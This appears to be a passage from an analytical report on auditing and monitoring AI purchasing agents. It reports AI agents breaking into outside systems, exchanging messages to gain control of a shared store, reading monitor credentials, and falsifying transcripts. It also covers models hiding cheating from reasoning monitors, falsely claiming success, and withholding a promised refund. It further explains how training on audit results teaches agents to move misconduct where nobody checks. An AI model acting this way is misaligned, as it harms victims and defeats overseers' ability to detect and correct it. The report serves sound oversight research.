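P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

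where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% |

The two middle values come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, even though three different companies developed them. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Making a forecasting error is different from missing an improper payment, so 0.77 only illustrates how little a second monitor might add.

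Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer increased this agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that set and 7 on another. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had made them. Buying the second monitor from another company may therefore help less than hoped, particularly if both are among the best available. However, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong.

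A second monitor can also add false alarms. If a flag from either monitor sends the case to a reviewer, and each has a 1% false-positive rate, the example firm gets between 100 and 200 false alarms a month instead of 100. To stay within the same review hours, the firm has to raise both thresholds, and each monitor then misses more misspending.

### Should the monitor be the same model as the agent?

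Many firms will want the agent to check its own purchases, because they already pay for the model. Whether that works seems to depend heavily on how they set it up. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate actions either in the conversation where they had taken them or in a new conversation that presented the same actions as material to review. In a programming test, the ratings separated correct from incorrect code with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its code in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction when the conversation presented the code as their own.

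In the bell-curve model, a fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 reduces the detection rate from 83% to 28% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A firm can easily avoid most of the bias by copying the log into a new conversation. The bias comes mainly from continuing the same conversation, since telling a model in a new one that it had written the code made little difference. The firm should also test the monitor on the agent's own purchases, because the bias was often weak or absent when models rated someone else's work.

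With that precaution, there is a good argument for using a strong monitor from the same model family as the agent. To detect a subtle problem in a long log, a monitor has to work out what the agent was doing, and a weaker model from another family may not be able to. If the purchasing agent runs on the best model available, a firm that insists on a different model for monitoring has to accept a worse monitor.

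The argument for using a different model as the monitor is that the monitor only matters when the agent has already made a mistake. Suppose a strong monitor from the agent's model family misses 10% of false invoices in general, and a weaker one from another family misses 25%. The monitor only checks invoices the agent has decided to pay, however, and a closely related model may well accept the same false ones. If the same-family monitor misses 50% of those and the other misses 30%, the firm should choose the weaker monitor. These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used models to grade other models' answers. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake, and some especially overrated models from the same company.

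Split purchases are less likely to result from a misunderstanding, since an agent that looks up the approval limit and then places two orders just below it has understood the situation. But a monitor built on a related model might also treat this as a sensible way to avoid delays and give it a low suspicion score. Stating clearly in the monitor's instructions that splitting an order to avoid approval is misconduct should reduce that risk, whichever model the firm uses.

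On current evidence, the choice of model family probably matters less than using a capable model in a fresh conversation and giving it information the agent didn't have. A second language model reading the same convincing invoice is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, but a manager who never received the consultant's advice is not. Advani's customer-service data hint at how much outside confirmation can help. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could check or change the records, the agent falsely claimed success in nearly half of all failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it did so in 3% of failures. The tasks differed in other ways too, so independent checking may explain only part of the gap.

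## Whether an agent learns which purchases escape audit

In the calculations so far, the five fictitious payments stayed the same whatever the firm checked. People who misspend money often change their methods when the checks change, and an AI agent might too. If misconduct moves to purchases that nobody reviews, reviewers will find less of it while the firm loses as much as before.

There are three ways an agent could come to misspend where nobody looks. Training can reward it for misconduct that nobody caught. On the job, it can infer from its instructions and past rejections what reviewers check. It can also learn this from other agents or from its own earlier notes.

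Only training can both make an agent inclined to misspend and teach it which purchases escape audit. An agent that just knows nobody reviews orders below $1,000 won't exploit that gap unless something else pushes it to, such as pressure to finish quickly or a planted instruction.

### Training that rewards whatever nobody caught

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the score can reflect only what the scorer noticed.

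Suppose an improper purchase scores 1 if nobody catches it, because the task looks finished, and −5 if someone does. Leaving the purchase alone scores 0. Reviewers check 20% of type A purchases and never check type B, and they recognise every improper purchase they check. The average scores for an improper purchase are then

type A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

type B: 1.0 × 1 + 0 × (−5) = +1

Training therefore makes improper purchases of type A rarer and those of type B more common. If the agent starts with 50 of each type a month, reviewers catch about ten. If training moves all 100 to type B, reviewers catch none, and a manager who sees only the audit results will think the training worked.

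An agent can learn which purchases escape audit without knowing that audits exist, if it tries both audited and unaudited purchases often enough for the scores to shape its behaviour.

The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every improper purchase they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of being caught on type A falls to 10% and the average score for type A rises to 0.9 − 0.5, or +0.4, so training encourages misconduct of both types.

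The agent also takes much longer to learn that improper type A purchases lower its average score than to learn that type B purchases raise it. An improper type B purchase always scores 1, but type A purchases score either 1 or −5, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so it takes nearly 600 attempts before their average of −0.2 is two standard errors below zero. Real audits would correct the agent even less. In the example firm, auditors who sample 2% of payments and recognize half the fictitious ones they see would catch 0.05 a month, or one every twenty months. Almost all the feedback to an agent trained on those results would be rewards for the payments that went through.

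An agent can learn which purchases escape audit if the firm or its supplier uses approvals and rejections of real purchases as training scores, which is tempting because the firm produces them anyway. The agent must also make some improper purchases during training, since training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs. A firm that buys a finished agent and never trains it can't teach it this way, although the developer may already have trained it against other imperfect checks.

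### Learning on the job and from others

An agent's instructions often reveal some of what reviewers check. For example, an agent has to know that orders above $5,000 need approval in order to request it, and this rule suggests that people check smaller orders less carefully. Past rejections reveal more, since an agent whose rejected purchases were all flights could infer that reviewers concentrate on travel.

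Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, model this kind of learning for Chilean market vendors who sold hake during a seasonal ban. A vendor starts with a belief about how often inspectors come and updates it every day:

expected inspection rate = (a + inspections seen) / (a + b + days observed)

The initial estimate is a / (a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more evidence it takes to change the vendor's mind.

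The same formula can describe an agent in the example above, where misspending is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below one in six. An agent that starts with a = 1 and b = 4 expects reviewers to check 20% of its purchases, which is enough to deter it. After two type B purchases that nobody checks, its estimate falls to 1/7 and misspending becomes worthwhile. An agent that starts with a = 10 and b = 40 has the same initial estimate, but each unchecked purchase lowers it less, so it takes eleven to bring the estimate below one in six.

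Language models may not reason like this, and agents usually have less information than the vendors did. A vendor sees the inspector arrive, but an agent typically hears about a review only when someone objects. If reviewers approve purchases silently, the agent can't tell a purchase that passed review from one that nobody read.

People fill such gaps by talking. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, surveyed 213 procurement officers in Chile, and 80% of them said they learned about the audit process from other public bodies, through joint training, documents or conversations. Agents that share a memory could pass on such lessons faster. One agent might record that a reviewer rejected a single large order but accepted two smaller ones, and every agent that reads the note could use it. The messages between agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that agents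 can exchange information about a check.

A complete log contains any shared notes, so a monitor can search them for information about what reviewers do and don't question. A preference learned in training leaves no such note and may show up only as a gradual change in what the agent buys.

Outsiders can adapt as well. Someone billing the firm through a fictitious vendor sees which invoices get paid and can keep the next one below the amount that led to a query. The firm therefore has to expect people outside it to adapt even if its agent learns nothing.

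### Deterrence, and what a penalty means for software

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain against the expected punishment. Misconduct doesn't pay when

probability of being caught × penalty > gain

In the training example, the gain from misspending is 1. Being caught lowers the agent's return by 6, the lost gain plus a penalty of 5, so the expected return is negative only if the probability of being caught exceeds one in six.

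Becker's condition takes the probability of detection as given, but in an inspection game the inspector chooses how often to review. Suppose a ten-minute review costs the example firm $10, and catching an improper payment saves $1,280. A calculating agent would not misspend if the firm reviewed every purchase, so the reviews would waste money, but it would misspend if the firm reviewed none. In the only stable outcome, both randomize. The firm reviews one purchase in six, which leaves the agent indifferent between misspending and not, and the agent misspends on about 0.8% of purchases (10 / 1,280), which leaves the firm indifferent about reviewing.

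In this game, a harsher penalty lets the firm review fewer purchases but doesn't reduce how often the agent misspends. If the score for being caught falls from −5 to −11, the firm needs to review only one purchase in twelve, and the agent still misspends on 0.8% of purchases.

The company can do better by committing to a review rate in advance. If it keeps reviewing slightly more than one purchase in six, even after months without a finding, misspending never pays. Managers find that hard because cutting reviews that find nothing looks like an obvious saving. A fixed review budget and software that picks purchases at random would make the commitment easier to keep.

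All this assumes a player that responds to penalties, but the usual penalties for employees make little sense for an agent, which can't go to jail or lose pay. A firm can shut the agent down or cancel its card, but that deters the next agent only if its training, instructions or memory include what happened. A fresh copy of the same model starts with whatever tendency the old one had, unlike employees who have heard about a colleague's dismissal and taken it as a warning.

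During training, a penalty is a low score that makes the behaviour less likely next time, whether or not the model fears anything. Training may leave the model still acting afterwards as though it wants to avoid rejection or shutdown, but a firm can't assume so. The agent's supplier is easier to deter, since it can lose the contract and can change the model.

For people, formal punishment is often a small part of deterrence. Chilean procurement officers told Gerardino and colleagues that formal sanctions for infractions were relatively rare. Yet 73% thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. They worried about their careers, what others would think and how they would see themselves. An agent has no career, so a review rate that keeps employees honest may be too low for it.

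### When to announce what will be checked

Firms that can't check everything have to decide whether to disclose what they will check. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Edward Lazear argued that the answer depends on how well the checks would deter misconduct if they were spread thinly. When there are too few police to deter speeding on every road, secret patrols change nobody's driving, so it is better to announce their locations and at least slow traffic there. Secrecy works better when there are enough police to deter speeding everywhere, because announcing the locations would tell drivers where they can speed.

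The next table applies this to the example firm's 10,000 purchases, again assuming perfect recognition and a threshold of one in six. The firm either reviews purchases at random or announces that it will review only one category, which contains 2,500 purchases.

| Reviews each month | Deterred by random reviews | Deterred by announced reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | None (5% chance of review) | The 2,500 in the category (20% chance) |
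| 2,000 | All 10,000 (20% chance) | The 2,500 in the category (80% chance) |

A firm with 500 reviews should therefore announce which category it will review, and one with 2,000 should keep its selection secret. This assumes that an agent deterred from misspending on travel won't misspend on software instead. Someone who wants a fixed sum and doesn't care how the invoice describes it will switch to a category that isn't being reviewed, so the announcement won't reduce the loss. The value of an announcement depends on how easily misspending shifts between categories, and the best evidence on that comes from audits of people.

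### How people responded to audits

Deterrence reduces the total amount of misconduct, while displacement moves it to something the auditors don't check. An audit's results look equally good in both cases, so someone has to measure the behaviour it leaves out to tell them apart.

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, experimentally varied the monitoring of call-centre employees to see whether they would cheat when they could get away with it. A significant fraction cheated more when monitored less, as Becker's model predicts, but many others did not respond to the monitoring rate. This is evidence about deterrence, and it suggests that a workforce includes some people who stay honest when unobserved. A firm that runs 500 copies of one agent doesn't have that mixture, so if the model has learned to exploit a gap in auditing, all 500 copies may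 exploit it.

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction started, Olken told a random selection of the villages that government auditors would certainly come, when the usual chance was about 4%. Afterwards, engineers dug samples from each road and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate the road's actual cost. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* puts the missing share of spending at 27.7% without the extra audits and 19.2% with them.

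That is a drop of almost a third, and it can't be due only to better paperwork, because the engineers measured the roads independently. But the auditors checked only accounts and construction, not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road than such relatives in other villages, when only 30% of all households had such work. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, though they might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

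In the Indonesian audits, every audited village was certain to be selected, yet about a fifth of the money still went missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and did not prove theft. Villages with better administrative ratings did have less money missing, so the ratings were informative, but they weren't the kind of evidence that gets anyone convicted. In terms of the five-step calculation, the Indonesian government had raised the chance of selection to 1, but the chances of recognition and follow-up stayed well below 1.

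*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) found much larger displacement in Philippine customs. Inspectors checked shipments from nine countries before departure but exempted those declared at less than $5,000. Importers apparently avoided inspection mainly by splitting larger shipments, much as a buyer splits an order to stay below an approval limit. The government cut the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November.

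Importers adapted within months. After the first cut, the share of imports worth between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply, and after the second it fell again. Compared with imports from countries outside the inspection programme, the share worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points over the whole period. But the share going to export processing zones, which were exempt from inspection and duty, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not reject that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. Some of the shift may have been legal, because a manufacturer could move its factory into a zone.

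The shift was larger for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. Yang explains this by the cost of switching, since an importer needs a presence or a partner in a zone and will pay for one only if enough duty is at stake. This is probably the most useful part of the study for a firm with an agent, because the difficulty of switching may be the main thing that keeps human misconduct from shifting. An employee has to find an accomplice or set up another shell company, while an agent may only have to describe a purchase under a different heading. If training taught it to do so, every copy can do it.

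Audits can also change behaviour when nobody is stealing. Chile's audit agency decided which public bodies to audit partly by a secret score, and Gerardino and colleagues compared bodies just above a cutoff in that score with otherwise similar bodies just below it. Those above the cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. In the year of the audit, the share of their spending that went through public auctions was 7 to 9 points lower, and the share that went through direct contracts, where an official picks the supplier, was 6 to 8 points higher. More than half of the increase in direct contracts used an "emergency" justification.

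That is the opposite of what the government wanted, and the reason was probably the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks aimed especially at auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. When the researchers had auditors record what they did on 105 contracts, the auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions. An official who made an occasional honest mistake could therefore look better by avoiding auctions. The study shows that officials shifted towards purchases with less scrutiny, but it doesn't show how much fraud moved with them.

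A purchasing agent might respond in the same way if its developer penalised it for every error that reviewers found. Asking three vendors for quotes produces a longer log, with more steps to criticise, than buying from the usual supplier, and more complete logging would widen that difference. The agent could become worse at purchasing without any misconduct.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited Chile's fish markets, and sent mystery shoppers to find out which vendors still sold hake despite a ban. Inspections reduced illegal sales but didn't eliminate them. Predictable schedules became less effective as vendors learned them and moved sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones, apparently because vendors learned more about the inspectors' weaknesses from each visit. Telling consumers about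 the ban reduced sales almost as cost-effectively as inspections did.

More review is therefore not always better when those under review can observe it. The fish vendors could study the inspections because they saw them happen, which is another reason to review an agent's purchases silently.

### Tests of AI systems

No published study seems to have shown an AI agent learning which purchases a spending audit leaves out. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, in which agents have shown the abilities this would require.

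Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, gave OpenAI models opportunities to break rules covertly and found evidence that awareness of being tested made the models less likely to do so. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A purchasing agent that passes a trial may therefore behave worse once the firm gives it a card.

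An agent's ability to recognize a test matters less in an ordinary audit than in a trial. When a firm selects payments at random after the agent has made them, the agent sees no sign of a test when it pays. It can respond only to a pattern in the selection, such as a rule that reviewers always read the first payment to a new vendor.

Training against a monitor comes closer to the example of type A and type B purchases. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong penalties, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Cheating with candid reasoning corresponds to type A, and cheating with innocent-looking reasoning to type B.

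The experiment shows that training can produce displacement in a language model, at least when the model gets many attempts and the monitor judges all of them. A firm's audits supply far fewer examples, given the calculated rate of one catch every twenty months. A developer who trains a model on millions of simulated purchases with an automatic check is therefore more likely to create the problem than a single firm using its real purchases.

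### Choosing remedies

Random selection is the obvious remedy for displacement because it gives every category some chance of review, but it does not guarantee deterrence. Suppose purchases of types A and B are equally common, and the firm spreads its reviews evenly, so that each purchase has a 10% chance of review. The agent no longer gains by switching to type B, but improper purchases of either type now earn an average score of 0.9 − 0.5, or +0.4, so the agent is rewarded for misspending on both.

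A developer can solve this more easily than an employer can, by changing how the agent's score penalizes misconduct. If the agent has a 10% chance of being caught, a penalty of more than 9 times the gain from misconduct lowers its expected score. At the example firm's 1% chance, the penalty would have to exceed 99 times the gain. Penalties that large are risky when reviewers make mistakes, because a few false accusations could teach the agent to avoid a whole class of proper purchases.

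Random selection also can't prevent an agent from favouring misconduct that reviewers read but don't recognise. If reviewers spot false deliveries of goods but miss false consulting, consulting is type B even when both are equally likely to be selected.

To adjust for uneven checklists, Gerardino and colleagues propose in their Chilean study that auditors could examine fewer steps of the longer procedure, look harder at the justification for using the shorter one, or audit heavy users of the shorter one more often. For example, a firm could have reviewers ask, for every direct purchase, why the agent did not get other quotes. These changes can reduce the total number of infractions found, but that may be worth accepting if the agent would otherwise stop asking for quotes.

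Keeping audit results out of training removes the agent's direct incentive to shift misconduct to purchases that escape audit. But it also prevents the developer from training on confirmed cases of misspending, which are examples it would want to use. Other bad incentives remain, such as a reward for finishing purchases quickly. The firm can still use audit findings outside training, for example to remove a vendor, narrow the agent's permissions or correct its instructions.

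Audit results can also influence an agent less directly, without being used to train it. If a firm tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the cleanest audit, it selects for agents that look good to its auditors. The effect is probably small when the firm chooses once among a few versions, but it grows if the developer keeps adjusting the agent until the findings disappear.

Feedback is harder to withhold when a purchase is rejected during daily work, because the agent needs to know why. The sensible compromise is to explain the spending rule but keep secret how purchases are selected for audit. A reviewer who rejects two orders of just under $10,000 can tell the agent that orders for the same need count as one purchase, which helps it follow the rule. Adding that the amounts prompted the review would mainly help it avoid notice.

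Some checks should never supply feedback, so that they can measure whether misconduct has moved. Olken's engineers similarly measured the roads without giving their results to the auditors. If the reviews that supply feedback find less and less misconduct while the separate checks keep finding the same amount, the misconduct has moved rather than declined.

Such a check needs more than a few spare reviews. If the example firm reserved 50 of its 200 monthly reviews for this, they would include one of the five fictitious payments about every forty months. The firm would use the time better if, once a year, it took one category that reviewers normally ignore, perhaps consulting below $2,000, and asked the supposed recipients of every service in it whether the work took place.

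If checking a category of purchases turns up a fictitious consultant, the firm can't keep the result entirely secret, because it has to stop paying the consultant. It can still keep the case out of the agent's training and memory, and not disclose how it found the vendor. The following year it should check a different category, since whoever sent the invoices now knows that the first one is being checked.

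## How misconduct by logged agents has come to light

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. These incidents, though not spending fraud, are useful evidence of how long a logged agent's misconduct can go unnoticed, because the companies had detailed records of the agents' actions and have published most of the relevant dates.

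### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions, each by a different Claude model. The models were taking tests that required them to break into fictional companies' systems. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests, and they got into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

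OpenAI's agents were also taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face in July. They seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The third case is loosely connected to spending. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal holds aggregated figures, not patients' medical histories.

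The next table has two rows for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim and the agents' owner noticed it separately.

| Incident | Date of the act | Records held | Monitoring in force | Who noticed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April for the earliest | Transcripts of every test run | Usual monitoring off | Anthropic, searching old runs | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
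| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (victim's side) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security logs | AI-assisted alerts | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| The same attack (owner's side) | 11–13 July | The agents' transcripts and messages | Security alerts, but little monitoring of reasoning in test runs | OpenAI, following up an alert about other activity | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | Records of training and test runs | Usual safeguards absent | OpenAI, searching old runs | At most 55 days |

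The date OpenAI discovered the Medicare case comes from documents a minister released to the Australian parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. Jose and Thomas also mention incidents involving Google's Gemini and Meta but don't date them, so the table omits them.

Detection and disclosure were sometimes far apart:

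| Incident | Owner recognised it | Owner told the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

Measuring time to detection from news reports would give 98 days for the Medicare case instead of 55. But the 55 days are also debatable, because detection requires that someone who can act knows about the problem. OpenAI could stop its own agent in August, but only the Australian agency that runs the portal could repair the portal. The agency's staff first read about the problem on 11 September, so detection took 85 days by that measure.

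The table includes only cases that someone found and made public. It omits any similar conduct in runs that nobody has searched, just as ACFE's study omits undetected frauds. The times therefore can't be averaged into a typical time to detection for AI agents. Two companies' test runs would also be a poor sample for purchasing.

Some of the incidents may not be misconduct. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. This distinction matters much less for detection than for blame, because the models broke into real companies whatever they believed, and nobody at Anthropic knew for weeks or months.

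### Months to notice, a day to search

Anthropic began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On the first day, staff found transcripts suggesting that a model had done so, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the end of the second day, they had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs.

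The April transcripts had been available the whole time, so better logging would not have made Anthropic notice any sooner. In July, a competitor's disclosure gave Anthropic's staff a reason to look and a specific thing to look for. In terms of the five steps, the chance that someone would select the April runs for checking rose from almost nothing to nearly 1 within two days.

The search was also well suited to software. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, much rarer than the example firm's fictitious payments. A search that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other runs would have produced about 141 false alarms. Checking them at 15 minutes each would have taken 35 hours, or a day's work for a small team. Anthropic gives no count of its false alarms, but two days is plausible if its search was about that accurate.

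It could be precise because the question was simple. A machine's log usually shows whether it reached an outside address when it should have been cut off from the internet. It is much harder to tell from a log whether a firm needed two days of consulting.

The example firm makes 140,000 purchases in fourteen months, almost as many as the runs Anthropic searched. If someone told the firm that a particular vendor was fictitious, it could find every payment to that vendor in minutes. If it learned only the method, such as a hidden instruction in an invoice, it could search the old logs for similar wording and would probably finish within days. Without any clue, it would have to score all 140,000 purchases for signs of misconduct, and a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 1,400 of the false alarms described earlier.

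A firm doesn't have to wait for a competitor's bad news. It could keep a list of known schemes and search each month's logs for all of them. Suppose such a search finds 90% of the schemes it is looking for, and a scheme that escapes one month has the same chance of being found the next. A new scheme would be half a month old, on average, at the first search, and the occasional miss would add about 0.1 months:

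0.5 + (1 − 0.9) / 0.9 ≈ 0.6 months

That is far shorter than the 14 months a typical billing scheme lasts. But the estimate covers only listed schemes that leave a recognisable trace in the log, and a convincing fictitious vendor might escape every search.

OpenAI's search for other incidents was slower and much larger. Information Age reports that it covered billions of training and test runs. The search had found the Medicare case by 12 August, about three weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the attack prompted the search. At both companies, old misconduct came to light because of newer misconduct elsewhere.

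Finding a suspicious run is also much easier than working out what happened in it. To study the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of AI processing on about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so an ordinary purchase would cost far less to analyse. Despite this spending, the researchers had to rely heavily on AI systems that made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were examining. One of the models under investigation had also produced the analysis, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

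Such an investigation also depends on an accurate log. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the small falsifications METR and Redwood found in some transcripts.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's nine days were short compared with Anthropic's three months or more, but its staff had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. The following dates come from OpenAI's technical report. METR and Redwood did not examine how the company handled the incident, so nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed the dates.

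- **26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using a shared software store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **5 July.** After the store had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, repaired the weaknesses they knew of and brought up a new one.
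- **7 July.** The cybersecurity tests resumed, and four days later agents broke into Hugging Face.

Here the first three steps of detection had worked: the systems had recorded the behaviour, an alert had flagged it, and people had read the evidence. They recognised that something was wrong but treated it as a technical fault to repair. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages between agents at the time.

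Whether the decision of 27 June was unreasonable depends partly on how many harmless alerts the same people were handling. Still, a firm with a purchasing agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer notices that the agent has added a vendor without approval. The reviewer fixes the fault by deleting the vendor and removing the agent's permission to add others, then closes the case without asking why the agent added the vendor or whether it has paid other companies that do not exist.

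An alert from a security monitoring tool eventually exposed OpenAI's agents by flagging their later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents had by then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. There is no sign that they used these credentials to hide anything. But because OpenAI found them through such a tool, a firm should keep the controls of its monitor as far from the agent as the controls of its log.

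OpenAI has since greatly expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this very attack, so the attack is a weak test of it. The company doesn't give a detection rate for other kinds of misconduct or a false-positive rate.

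OpenAI's new rule for handling alerts may be more valuable than the better monitor. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The earlier default was roughly the opposite. The 27 June test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

A firm could apply the same rule by holding a flagged payment until someone confirms it. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the example firm would hold about 100 proper payments a month. Vendors would hardly notice a delay of half an hour, but if reviewers took a week, the firm's managers would probably soon drop the rule.

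### What the victims noticed

Hugging Face discovered the attack without access to the agents' logs. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it says a language model sorting through its security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI systems to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

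Hugging Face knew about the misconduct for several days without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts during that time but did not know about the misconduct. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

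This is a form of reconciliation, except that each half of the evidence belonged to a different organisation. Similarly, with spending, a customer may know that a refund never arrived, while the firm has a log in which its agent reported sending it. Either record alone looks unremarkable, or at least inconclusive.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. The Australian government had not detected the access to the Medicare portal either, and the prime minister said that the investigation would examine why. Of the four victims whose accounts are known, only Hugging Face noticed anything before the agent's owner did. It also suffered by far the largest attack, with tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The agent in the Medicare case acted alone, and Information Age reports that it was active at around four to five in the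 morning.

An outsider can also notice a problem and deal with it without telling the agent's owner. In one of the Anthropic cases, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but nobody connected it with an AI company's test, and Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review in July.

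Even when an outsider sends a warning, it can sit unread. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare incident in an email that reached a public inbox for security reports early on 10 September. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

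But most of the delay was on OpenAI's side. It had documented the incident at least 29 days before it wrote. Bot Mutiny reports the company wanted to finish its investigation first and now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A firm that discovers a problem with an agent's payments may also be tempted to wait, although the affected vendor or customer could often help it understand what happened.

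### Cases closer to spending

In four cases, agents mishandled money or resources that cost money. Three of the cases come from experiments or training, and the amounts were small or unstated. The cases differ mainly in whether the log was enough to expose the problem.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of AI agents on nine standard tests, one of which includes simulated airline bookings. The researchers used language models to inspect the logs and found behaviour that nobody had reported before, including agents misusing credit cards when they booked flights.

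The log alone was probably enough here because a simulation has no outside world, so the customer's request, the payment rules and the card the agent used were all in the same record. A score for the run can show that a booking was wrong, but not that the agent charged the wrong card. A real firm would have to log its spending rules and the customer's permission too, or a reader could not tell whether a card was misused.

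In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. It sold some goods at a loss and gave discounts when people persuaded it to, which was poor business but not misconduct. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

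An invented payment account is easy to trace in a log, but a customer who tries to pay can also discover it. In another episode, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. A real employee, who knew at once that no such conversation had taken place, pointed this out. Someone reading the log could also have established that the conversation never happened.

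A later simulation by Andon Labs comes closer to deliberate misconduct. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending machine business, had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, reasoning that every dollar counted. The log alone was enough to reveal this, because it recorded the promise, the failure to pay and the reason. Without the written reasoning, a reader might have taken the missing refund for an oversight. In a real business, the customer would probably have complained as well, so this kind of misconduct can also be detected independently of the log, whereas a payment to a fictitious vendor would prompt no such complaint.

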